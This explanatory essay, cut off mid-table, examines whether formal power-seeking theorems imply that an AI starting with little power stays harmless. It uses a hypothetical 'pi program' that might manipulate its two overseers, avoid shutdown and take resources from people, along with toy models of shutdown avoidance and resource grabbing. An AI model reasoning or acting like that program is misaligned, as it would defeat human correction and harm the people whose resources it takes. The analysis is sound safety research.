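# Power-seeking in optimal agents: does starting with little power keep an agent harmless?

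## The question and the concepts it needs

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to bring about outcomes, for example by staying switched on, collecting money or computing time, or keeping its options open. Researchers disagree about whether future systems will behave this way, and part of the disagreement is mathematical. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep a range of options available and, where shutdown is possible, to avoid it. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by real systems might become plausible. The tendency alone also does not settle what happens when an agent starts with little power.

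A hypothetical program on a company's server plans better than the people who run it. Its training went wrong, and it now has the unwanted goal of calculating as many decimals of pi as possible. It has no money and controls no machine beyond its slice of the server. It can communicate with the outside only through a text window, where two employees ask it questions and read its answers. More computers would let it calculate more decimals, so it has a use for power, but it has almost none now. The question is whether having so little power makes it harmless.

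A system that starts with little power may seek more and fail to get it, so the question bears on one step of a longer argument, the step from seeking power to disempowering people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides that argument into six premises. The first two are that people will be able to build capable planning systems and will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to use. The last three are that some systems in use will seek power and do great damage, that this will scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Disempowerment here means people losing their ability to bring about what they want, including the ability to correct or stop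 an AI system. Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises hold by 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

### Agents, rewards and optimal policies

In their theorems, Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. For example, the agent, which chooses the actions, could be a small delivery robot in an office. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, what it is carrying and how much charge its battery has. The actions are the robot's possible moves, such as rolling to the water cooler, rolling to the kitchen or docking at the charger. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot reached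 the current state.

A reward function gives each state a number. Let a glass of water on the desk count 2, a cup of coffee on the desk 5 and every other state 0, and let the robot park for good after one delivery. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts, so that a reward t minutes away counts γᵗ times its face value. For a policy that takes the robot through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the value is

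R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

or the average of such sums, where chance plays a part. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds.

Suppose the water takes one minute to deliver and the coffee four. At γ = 0.5 the water is worth 1 and the coffee about 0.3, so the optimal policy fetches water. At γ = 0.9 the water is worth 1.8 and the coffee about 3.3, and the optimal policy goes to the kitchen. (The two break even near γ = 0.74.)

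If the robot's battery is low, it may have enough charge for the cooler but need two minutes at the charger before it can make the kitchen trip. Coffee then takes six minutes in all. At γ = 0.9 it is still worth about 2.7, more than the water, so the optimal policy starts at the charger even though the reward function assigns no reward to charging. The same is true if the coffee is replaced with tea or a sandwich of the same worth. Shutdown works similarly. If a cleaner switches the robot off for good before it has delivered anything, its total reward is 0, so any policy that avoids the cleaner and delivers something does better. This would reverse only if the reward function assigned a high reward to the off state itself.

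### Why survival and resources serve many goals

More than a decade before the theorems, Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. A drive is a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's talk at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), used a chess robot as its main example. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so letting someone turn it off would be a very bad choice by its own standard. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a robot built only for chess has no prior reason to avoid hurting people to get them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that a nine-year-old nephew could follow the argument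 for self-protection and explain it to friends. An article in Scientific American makes the same argument about a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee, which would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the name and wording that most later writers use. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that several instrumental values (things worth having for the sake of something else) are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its goal, across many different final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He had doubts about the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People wouldn't normally speak of a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with many of their other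 goals.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. This definition makes the case for survival precise. A destroyed agent has only one prospect, the course events take without it. With some idealisation, a surviving agent can have that same prospect by doing nothing, and it usually has others too, so survival removes no options. Money, energy or computing power can add options of every kind, though Tarsney concedes that the claim that they help with any goal whatever requires a good deal of idealisation.

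Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into faster computation, backup systems or defences, which would serve almost any goal. Even an agent with a small goal could use more resources. One that aimed to make 32 paperclips could use them to check repeatedly that there really were 32, as long as acquiring them had no relevant downside and it had no better use for its time. But Bostrom adds that weak agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that it is not worth spending what they have to get more, and that the same may be true of agents among competitors of similar strength. The original thesis therefore allows for agents that could use more resources but do not seek them.

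Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that agents are likely to pursue something just because it is useful to them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. And an agent that does pursue power may want far less of it than would disempower humanity. This is a good objection to careless uses of the thesis. But for an optimal agent in an MDP, the reward function already includes everything the agent cares about, including any scruples, and the optimal policy does what scores best on balance. The dispute then becomes about which reward functions real systems are likely to have. The pi program is assumed to have an unwanted goal and no scruples, so its weak position is the main thing keeping it from doing harm.

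### Three meanings of "little power"

"Little power" can mean that an agent holds few resources now, that it can only ever reach a few outcomes, or that others have more power than it does.

Turner and colleagues' formal measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do from a state over many reward functions. It depends on what the agent can reach from that state, not on its resources as such. A robot with a nearly flat battery beside a free charger has few resources, but two minutes later it can go anywhere in the office. The same robot, fully charged but locked in a storeroom it cannot leave, will never affect anything outside the room.

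Having less power than others is another distinct concept. If a second robot arrives in the office with a larger battery and a key to the street door, and never gets in the first robot's way, the first robot still has the same charge and can reach the same rooms. But it is now the less powerful of the two.

Rank can matter a great deal once agents can take things from each other. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that can appropriate resources only from people with less power than itself, so it has to take from the weak before it can develop the power to take from the strong. In a simplified version, suppose that power equals holdings and the AI has 10 units among people who hold 5, 8 and 12. It can take the 5 and the 8, which brings it to 23, and then take the 12. If the people instead hold 11, 12 and 13, the AI can't take anything.

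Whether the pi program is harmless depends on which kind of weakness it has. If it can never reach more than a handful of outcomes, it is harmless as long as none of them is harmful, and no theorem about the value of options changes that. If it only lacks resources at present, we can conclude very little, because it might gain them through the two employees on the other side of the text window, who have bank accounts, passwords and colleagues. If it is merely weaker than the people around it, the answer depends largely on whether they notice an attempt to gain power and act against it in time.

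### A plan that exists and a plan the agent can find

Suppose the kitchen door has a keypad with a four-digit code. One of the robot's possible policies is to go to the door and type the correct code on the first attempt. This policy exists whether or not the robot has any information about the code, and it is optimal when coffee is worth the trip, because it wastes no time on wrong guesses. A robot that has to guess will need about 5,000 attempts on average. If three wrong codes lock the keypad permanently, its chance of getting in is 3 in 10,000.

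The definition of an optimal policy takes full knowledge of the environment for granted, and so a theorem about optimal policies is a theorem about which plans exist and how they rank. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a short result that makes the limit plain. Let the set of policies open to an agent grow from Π₁ to Π₂, while the old policies stay available at the same value and without extra cost. Then the best attainable value cannot fall:

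sup V over Π₂ ≥ sup V over Π₁

where "sup" (supremum) stands for the highest value that policies in the set reach or approach. The two sides may be equal, and the inequality implies nothing about whether a policy that a system has actually learned makes good use of the extra options.

Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal model of highly intelligent agents, and leave extending the theory to learned policies for future work. Bostrom expects the gap between actual and optimal agents to narrow with ability, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. Carlsmith includes part of the requirement in his description of the dangerous systems, which make plans and have models of the world that represent with reasonable accuracy the results of gaining power over people. For the pi program the gap is large. Some series of messages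 may well lead the two employees, step by step, to hand it a data centre. To find that series, the program would have to predict two particular people very well, with few chances to practise and with the risk that one odd message gets it switched off.

### Four conditions

The pi program's goal leads to disempowerment only if four conditions all hold. If any of them fails, the program may still do damage, but it does not take control away from people except by accident.

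Some sequence of actions must lead from the program's starting position, where it has only a text window, to power, meaning resources and reach on a scale that matters.

A program's gain in power harms people only if it is also a loss for them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reasons that optimal policies would conflict with humans because such policies seek nearly all available resources, resources are finite, and people want them for other purposes. It labels this reasoning speculation. Tarsney gives a counterexample to any automatic link between one agent's gain in power and another's loss. If friends order a pizza together and each will go along with any topping another suggests, they all have complete power over the result at once. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

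An agent has reason to try to seize control only if it expects to gain more from the attempt than from cooperating. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw at least some realistic chance of success. Bostrom grants that an agent that cares only about decimals of pi might promote human welfare while that was the best way to get them, but warns that it would turn against humanity as soon as it expected to get more decimals by destroying it. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict rather little in a world of many competing powers, where trying to gain more power is very risky.

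Finally, the program must be able to find the plan, using what it knows and what it can try out before someone stops it.

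## What the power-seeking theorems say about a weak starting position

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER, their average of how well an agent could do from a state across many reward functions, with the formula

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value that an optimal policy earns from state s at discount rate γ. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, and the formula subtracts it because the agent receives it whatever it does. E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. A reward of 1 at every step after the first is worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ) and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the fraction in front, (1 − γ)/γ, brings it back to 1, so POWER is a kind of average reward per step.

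The simplest distribution gives each state an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in an off state has no choices left and receives that state's reward at every step. This reward averages 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2, the score of an agent with no influence. An agent that can move immediately to any of n states and stay there can choose the one with the highest reward, which averages n/(n + 1). This average is 2/3 for two states, 3/4 for three and 9/10 for nine.

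Access to a state adds less to an agent's POWER if the agent cannot stay there. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state. If it can also stay at the neighbour, its POWER is 2/3. If the neighbour always sends it straight back, it can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step, and the POWER of a far-sighted agent drops to 7/12.

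### A weak state with a way out

Suppose an agent in a weak state can either stop, which puts it in an off state for good, or step to a hub. From the hub it can move to any of nine final outcomes, where it stays. For the pi program, the weak state would be the text window, the hub would be a rented data centre, and the final outcomes would be nine things it could do with the computers. Rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

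If γ is near 0, only the next step counts. From the weak state the agent can move either to the off state or to the hub, so it gets the better of two random rewards and its POWER is 2/3. At the hub it gets the best of nine, so its POWER is 9/10. By this measure, the agent has less power at the start than it would have at the hub.

For a far-sighted agent, however, the weak state has slightly more POWER than the hub. With γ near 1, the extra step through the hub barely reduces the agent's return, so the weak state gives effective access to ten final outcomes: the nine beyond the hub and the off state. Its POWER is therefore 10/11, or about 0.91. The hub's POWER is still 9/10, because an agent that has reached the hub can no longer reach the off state.

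We can calculate the values in between by comparing stopping with going to the hub. Let M be the best of the nine final rewards. Stopping gives the off state's reward at every step. Going to the hub gives R(hub) once and M at every later step, for a discounted average of (1 − γ)R(hub) + γM per step. The POWER of the weak state is the average of the larger of these two per-step rewards. Because the off state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that going to the hub beats stopping equals the average of (1 − γ)R(hub) + γM, which is 0.5 + 0.4γ.

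| Discount rate γ | POWER of the weak state | POWER of the hub | POWER of the off state | Goals for which going to the hub is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 86% |
| near 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 90% |

The weak state overtakes the hub at a discount rate of about 0.975. Turner and colleagues also prove that no state can have more POWER than the average reward of the best state in the environment. This environment has twelve states, so the limit is 12/13, or about 0.92. For a far-sighted agent, the weak state's POWER is 98 percent of that limit.

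If we remove the step to the hub, the agent can only stop, and its POWER falls to 1/2 at every discount rate, even though it holds the same resources as before. An agent with few resources is therefore weak in the formal sense only if it has no open path, in which case it is as weak as an agent can be. If the data centre costs money that the pi program does not have and cannot get, an accurate model of the program's situation would leave out the step to the hub.

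### Why a low level does not remove the tendency

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to a state with at least as much POWER, on average, as the other does. The definition does not depend on the agent's current POWER. In the example, stepping to the hub seeks POWER compared with stopping because the hub has 0.9 and the off state has 0.5. The far-sighted agent starts with 0.91, so it loses a little POWER by going to the hub, but the step still counts as power-seeking because the only alternative would leave it with much less.

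The agent's starting POWER can be almost as low as possible without weakening the tendency at all. Suppose the step to the hub succeeds only 1% of the time, and a failed attempt puts the agent in the same off state as stopping would. A far-sighted agent in the weak state then has a POWER of about 0.504, barely more than an agent with no influence. Trying to reach the hub is still optimal for nine goals in ten, because failing is no worse than stopping.

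Suppose instead that a failed attempt leads to another final state with its own random reward. The agent can now choose between two likely endings, so its POWER rises to about 0.67. But trying for the hub is now optimal for only 50.4 percent of goals, because an attempt almost always ends in the failure state, which is better than the off state for half of all goals. The agent therefore has more POWER than in the previous case but a weaker tendency to try for the hub. To predict what a weak agent will do, we need to know what each of its actions leads to, including when it fails, because POWER alone is a poor guide.

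The tendency also exists where it can do no harm. Suppose the robot locked in the storeroom has an off switch and two places where it could stand permanently. If it is far-sighted, staying on is optimal for two-thirds of goals, although nothing it does affects anyone outside the room.

### Near and distant improvements

Many differences in what we would call power hardly matter to a far-sighted agent. Suppose an agent can move with certainty between two states in a single step, in either direction. Turner and colleagues show in Proposition 5.5 that if all rewards lie between b and c, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ).

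With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So if a program can rent a server in one step and give it up in one step, it has nearly the same POWER with the server as without it, because it can do almost the same things in the long run either way. But the conditions are strict, so the proposition does not cover a rental that may fall through or a purchase that the program cannot undo.

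The bound also loosens with distance, because the differences can add up to m(1 − γ) between states m such steps apart. At γ = 0.99 this reaches 0.5 after fifty steps. POWER with these random rewards always lies between 1/2 and 1, so at that distance the bound no longer limits how much the two states can differ in POWER.

The hub example behaves similarly if we lengthen the path. If the hub is k steps away, with nowhere to stop or turn off on the way, going there is optimal for a share 0.5 + 0.4γᵏ of goals. For a hub 100 steps away and γ = 0.99, the share is about 65 percent. At γ = 0.9 it is practically 50 percent, because the agent gives almost no weight to rewards a hundred steps away and compares stopping with the first few states along the path. A long path from weakness to power therefore attracts an agent only if its horizon is long enough to include the end of the path.

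### What "most reward functions" means

These figures assume that rewards are independent and uniform, but POWER depends on the choice of distribution. If we were sure that the agent's goal rewarded only being switched off, the off state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted results that did not depend on one choice of distribution, so they take any reward function and shuffle it, keeping the same list of rewards but changing which states get them.

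The hub environment has twelve states. A reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has twelve shuffled versions, one for each state that could hold the 1. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward does strictly better by going to the hub in the nine versions that reward an outcome beyond it, and strictly better by stopping in the one version that rewards the off state. The other two versions reward the weak state or the hub. The agent cannot stay in either, so its average reward is 0 whatever it does.

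If all twelve rewards are different, there are 479,001,600 versions. The highest final-state reward is equally likely to be at any of the ten final states, so going to the hub is optimal in nine-tenths of the versions.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all shuffled versions of a reward function an orbit. They say one action is better than another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour the first action as favour the second. An even split would pass this test, so the theorems include extra conditions under which the opposite claim fails. The definition also covers probability distributions over goals, since we can shuffle those in the same way. Tarsney uses a similar symmetry to represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals, in decision trees where the agent may value final outcomes in any way.

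The definition guarantees only half of an orbit, but the share can be larger. In the hub example it is nine-tenths, because there are nine endings on one side and one on the other. With 99 endings beyond the hub, it would be 99 percent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows more generally that the share of goals that favour power grows with the amount of power at stake, and it extends the theorems to many agents that are not optimal.

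### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state, which we can call the wide and the narrow one. Turner and colleagues describe each course the agent could follow after either action by its discounted number of visits to every state. The wide action must offer a copy of everything the narrow one offers, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns every course that begins with the narrow action into one that begins with the wide action.

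Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition. If the agent can never return to its present state after the narrow action, the wide action leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions over goals. If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking those actions, the wide action is also optimal for most reward functions. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. If the wide action offers an extra option that is the single best course for some goal, the same claims with the two actions swapped are false.

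Turner and colleagues apply the proposition to a robot in a room with a vase. Immediately breaking the vase removes options and adds none, which suggests that optimal policies tend to leave it intact. But the hub example does not meet the proposition's conditions. An agent that stops reaches its final state at the next step. An agent that goes through the hub takes one step longer to reach its final state, and swapping states cannot remove that delay.

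Theorem 6.13 covers such cases by considering only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. A delay does not matter to these agents, because their average reward depends on the share of time they spend in each state in the long run. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another set, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns that could be optimal for some reward function. Then most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set. In the example, the larger set is the nine outcomes and the smaller set is the off state alone. Swapping the off state with any of the nine gives the copy.

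The result on shutdown, Corollary 6.14, follows from this. If there are at least two states in which the agent can remain, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. If there are at least three, the reverse claim, that most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the chosen state, is false. For an ordinary state this is a modest result. A robot that can stand still anywhere in a room will usually not end up in the exact centre, but it may well cross the centre on its way. But an agent that enters an off state never leaves, so it can end up elsewhere only by never entering. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown altogether.

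Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts kill the player. They keep the rules of the game but allow any reward function, so most of the goals they consider are unrelated to the usual score. If the player walks into a ghost, the game stays on the final screen forever. The player can reach thousands of other long-run patterns by going in other directions, so most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately.

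The corollary applies however little the agent can do, as long as there are three states in which it could remain. It therefore covers the pi program even if the program can only ever run in one of two modes or be off. The corollary also assumes that the agent has a way to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues write that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". If the company wipes the server every night whatever the program does, the program always ends in the off state and gains nothing by resisting. Weakness can thus protect people from an agent that has reason to avoid shutdown, as long as the agent is too weak to prevent it.

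Turner and colleagues also only partly connect their results for agents that do not discount (γ = 1) to agents that discount very little. POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. But they leave to future work how the actions that are optimal at γ = 1 relate to those that are optimal just below it. All their results assume a finite number of states.

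### When power is a detour

Optimal policies don't always seek POWER, even though POWER measures how well an agent can do. Turner and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, and the following layout gives the same numbers. A far-sighted robot stands at a junction, where it can go north to a landing or north-east to a fork. At the landing, it can stay for good or walk on to the fork. The fork leads to two rooms that the robot can't leave.

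The robot can end up in any of three places from the landing, which gives the landing a POWER of 3/4. It can end up in only two from the fork, which gives the fork 2/3. Going north therefore seeks more POWER. But for two goals in three, the best place is one of the rooms, and the robot should go straight to the fork because spending a minute on the landing would leave it less time in the room it prefers. Going north is optimal for only one goal in three. POWER is an average over all goals, and the option of staying on the landing raises that average even though it doesn't help with most goals.

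When the best delivery is water, going to the charger first is a detour for the office delivery robot, because it already has enough charge to reach the cooler. A weak agent whose goal is within reach may do best to pursue it directly, even if more power would give it many more options.

Turner and colleagues identify one situation in which the two tendencies go together. When the agent chooses between branches that lead to separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other, the branch with the larger set tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal for an agent that maximises average reward. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Examples include the choice between stopping and the hub, and any choice between staying on and permanent shutdown.

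### From keeping options to taking resources

None of these theorems is about money, energy or people. In their paper's discussion, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results and conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 will usually gather resources to gain power, and that this will leave other agents in the same environment worse off. They add that it is not yet formally understood if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

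An MDP has only one agent with a reward function. The people who work with the pi program would appear in it only through the transition probabilities, for instance as a 5 percent chance that an odd request leads one of them to switch the program off. Nothing in the model represents whether they are better or worse off. The theorems would apply equally whether the nine outcomes beyond the hub gave the program control over everyone or affected no one.

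Thorstad argues that this leaves most of the case for catastrophic risk unsupported. He separates claims that other writers tend to conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or survival, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first in his thesis of instrumental convergence, and Thorstad's bank example was an objection to that step. The argument for existential risk needs a far stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many agents would pursue such things to such a degree that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

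The theorems support Goal Pursuit better than they support the stronger claim. The reward function already includes any scruples the agent has, so a proof that staying on is optimal for most reward functions shows more than that staying on would be useful. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of his critique, Thorstad counts the work of Turner and colleagues among the results that establish Goal Pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, though not for achieving power.

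Thorstad considers two ways to argue from the theorems to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The first is that an agent with many options needs resources to use them and needs to keep people from closing them off. Thorstad replies, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people may itself close off options, since it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. And even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake.

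The second route starts from the fact that agents with many different goals seek POWER. But POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to reach its goals, so an agent that wants to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales will seek it too. Whether this harms people depends on what the agent wants and how much of the world it needs, and neither appears in the theorems.

Thorstad is right about this gap, and it is wider for a weak agent. If a powerful agent avoids shutdown, people may already have lost the ability to correct it. The pi program could avoid shutdown just by answering questions so usefully that nobody wants to turn it off, which would fit the theorem and harm nobody.

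Thorstad grants that avoiding shutdown still matters to the larger argument, because it is a reply to the suggestion that people could simply switch a dangerous system off. He calls using the theorems for anything more "premise shifting". The theorems support a claim about what an agent would do if it already had a goal that threatened people, but writers then treat them as evidence that it would have such a goal.

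### Do permutations tell us anything about real goals?

Counting shuffled reward functions works as a forecast only if the shuffled versions are about equally likely. Thorstad tests this with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, in which a large network of states replaces the single off state. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

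In the hub example, suppose that stopping leads to a Dreamland of 90 states, in any of which the agent can remain. A far-sighted agent now has 99 places where it could end up, and only nine of them lie beyond the hub. With independent uniform rewards, going to the hub is optimal for one goal in eleven, down from nine in ten. By the logic of the theorems, we could make most agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland with a great many states.

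Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorems has two replies, each with a drawback. The defender can accept the conclusion, but then the danger has an easy technical fix. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep states are much alike and value them similarly. This second reply is surely better, and Thorstad has considerable sympathy for it, but it requires giving up the assumption that every state is equally likely to hold the highest reward. Without that assumption, we can no longer infer much about how many goals favour shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

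Dreamland undermines the use of figures like nine in ten as estimates of how real agents will behave. It does not affect the argument from Omohundro's chess robot, because that argument does not rely on counting permutations.

Thorstad's other example is a man who can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If we swap the values, he robs her. If we add blackmail and murder, valued at −150 and −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, and 18 of them make some crime his best choice. But the extra options don't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his values come from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, not from a random draw among the 24 assignments. Thorstad expects something similar of an intelligent agent whose training was reasonably good, even if far from perfect.

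Turner and colleagues anticipated the point. They note in a footnote that their claims about "most" reward functions weight every member of an orbit equally, and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In the discussion they add that an arbitrary reward function should lead us to expect power-seeking only if we know nothing else about it, and that in practice we know designers usually try to specify a good one. They answer that it may still be hard to find members of the orbit that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

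They do not argue for this at length, and Thorstad had already raised the issue in his earlier paper, where he called it designer neutrality. He wrote that if the theorems assume nothing about the people who build an agent, they show at most that those people should exercise some judgement. A separate argument would be needed to show that choosing a good reward function is difficult. In the same paper, he complains that many arguments treat AI systems as wise enough to overcome humanity, despite limited starting resources and active opposition, yet too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. The dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* partly answers this complaint. An intelligent system may well know what people wanted from it, but it will act on that knowledge only if its goal gives it a reason to.

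Shuffling rewards among outcomes is also a poor model of how designers make mistakes. Someone who rewards a delivery robot for putting coffee on the desk might forget to penalize damage to the carpet, or might count an empty cup as a delivery. Nobody would accidentally assign the coffee reward to the building burning down, though that is one of the permutations. Realistic mistakes may or may not give an agent an incentive to seek power, so we have to examine them one at a time.

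The dispute about counting makes little difference for the pi program, because we already know its goal and need not estimate how many other goals would favour power. We do not know whether its weak starting state, the text window, has a step to the hub. That depends on the server, the two employees and what the program can obtain from them.

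## How an agent can grow from few resources

In an MDP, a step from the text window to a data centre either exists or does not. In practice, an agent usually grows in stages, using the little it has to get a little more. Omohundro assumes such stages in his argument about resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned that argument into a model with an explicit stock of resources, so we can ask what happens when the stock is empty.

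### Regions, resources and actions

The model's world consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks one action for each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Halting needs no resources, so the agent always has at least one possible action. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and unassigned resources carry over to the next step.

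Almost anything can be a resource in this model. A machine, for instance, is a resource the agent must hold before it can turn ore into metal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel similarly, so the agent can't affect a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to get there.

The agent's goal is a utility function, which scores the final state of the world by adding up a separate score for each region:

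U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

If every state of a region has the same score, the agent is indifferent to that region and acts there only to get resources to use elsewhere. The agent always follows the best plan its resources allow. Because only the final state counts, it loses nothing by taking a slow route, unlike an agent that discounts later rewards.

For the pi program, one region would be its own storage, where its goal is to hold as many decimals as possible. The company's other machines, the data centre, and the office where the two employees work would be regions it is indifferent to.

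### Free lunches and cheap lunches

A plan for one region is a cheap lunch if every action in it returns at least the resources it uses, and at least one action produces something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Picking up a spare battery from the floor is a free lunch for the office robot. Taking the battery from a locked cupboard is a cheap lunch if the robot has the key, because it needs the key but still has it afterwards.

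Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe cheap lunches as actions that "pay for themselves" and give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their definition is stricter than this example, because it requires every single action to return what it used. An agent that builds a solar panel has less energy until the panel recovers what went into making it. Unlike a rich agent, a poor one may run out of energy before then.

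Theorem 1 concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. If the agent has an optimal plan that leaves enough resources unassigned for a cheap lunch in that region, then at least one optimal plan takes new resources from the region. This is because the agent gets back everything it puts in, so its plans elsewhere do not suffer. The same is true of a free lunch, for which the agent needs no spare resources (Corollary 1). In both cases, another optimal plan might leave the region untouched.

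Theorem 2 closes this gap when the resources are useful. Let u be the most value the agent can get elsewhere without resources from the region. If a cheap lunch in the region would give the agent the resources for a plan worth more than u, then every optimal plan takes something from the region.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region. If the region's state can change the agent's score by at most Δ, the theorem requires the better plan to be worth more than u + Δ. Suppose the state of the employees' office can change the pi program's score by at most 5 points. Every optimal plan takes resources from the office if they would raise the program's score elsewhere by 20, but the theorem does not apply if they would raise it by only 3.

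The agent's starting resources affect Theorem 2 in two opposite ways. An agent with few resources can achieve little on its own, so u is low and outside resources are more likely to improve on it, which gives the agent more reason to take them. But fewer cheap lunches are feasible with its starting resources, so it has fewer ways to take more.

Under these definitions, an agent that starts with no resources can take only actions that need none. If some series of these actions in a region produces a resource, the series is a free lunch, since the agent had no resources to lose. If no region offers a free lunch, the agent will never have any resources, however intelligent it is. But a single free lunch may be enough, because the agent can use what it gains for a cheap lunch in another region, and then use the gains from that for a larger one.

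The pi program might gain resources through its ordinary work. If the company gives more computing time to programs whose answers the employees like, the program can gain computing time by giving good answers, without using more resources than it already does.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region contains the same number of places, and each place holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region. Burning a bit permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. The agent can use one unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may give some regions more weight than others.

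Suppose there are two regions with ten places each. People live in one, and the agent is indifferent to it. The agent's own region contains ten 0s. The agent starts with no energy, but burning a bit doesn't require any. It burns all ten bits in the human region, uses the ten units of energy this releases to flip its own bits, and ends with ten 1s, the highest possible score. An agent that started with four units would also end with ten 1s, so starting resources make no difference to how well the agent does.

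Starting resources do make a difference to the human region. The agent with four units needs to burn only six bits there, and an agent with ten units doesn't need to burn any. In this example, the agent that starts with the least energy does the most damage, because it has to get all its energy from somewhere else. But more starting energy protects the human region only if the agent has modest uses for energy. If it had a hundred 0s to flip across ten regions of its own, it would burn every bit in the human region even if it started with 80 units.

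An agent that gives the human region some weight does not leave it alone either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that such an agent leaves at most one 0 there. It turns bits into 1s or burns them for energy, regardless of the pattern the people living there might have preferred.

### When entry has a price

An agent in the Bit Universe can grow easily because it needs no energy to burn its first bits. In the following variant, which is not in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper, the agent can burn bits in the human region only while it holds at least 3 units of energy. It starts with none, and the only bits that burn are the ten in the human region and those in its own region. It wants to use the energy to flip bits in a third region, which has plenty of 0s to flip.

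| Bits in the agent's own region | Bits it can burn in the human region | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
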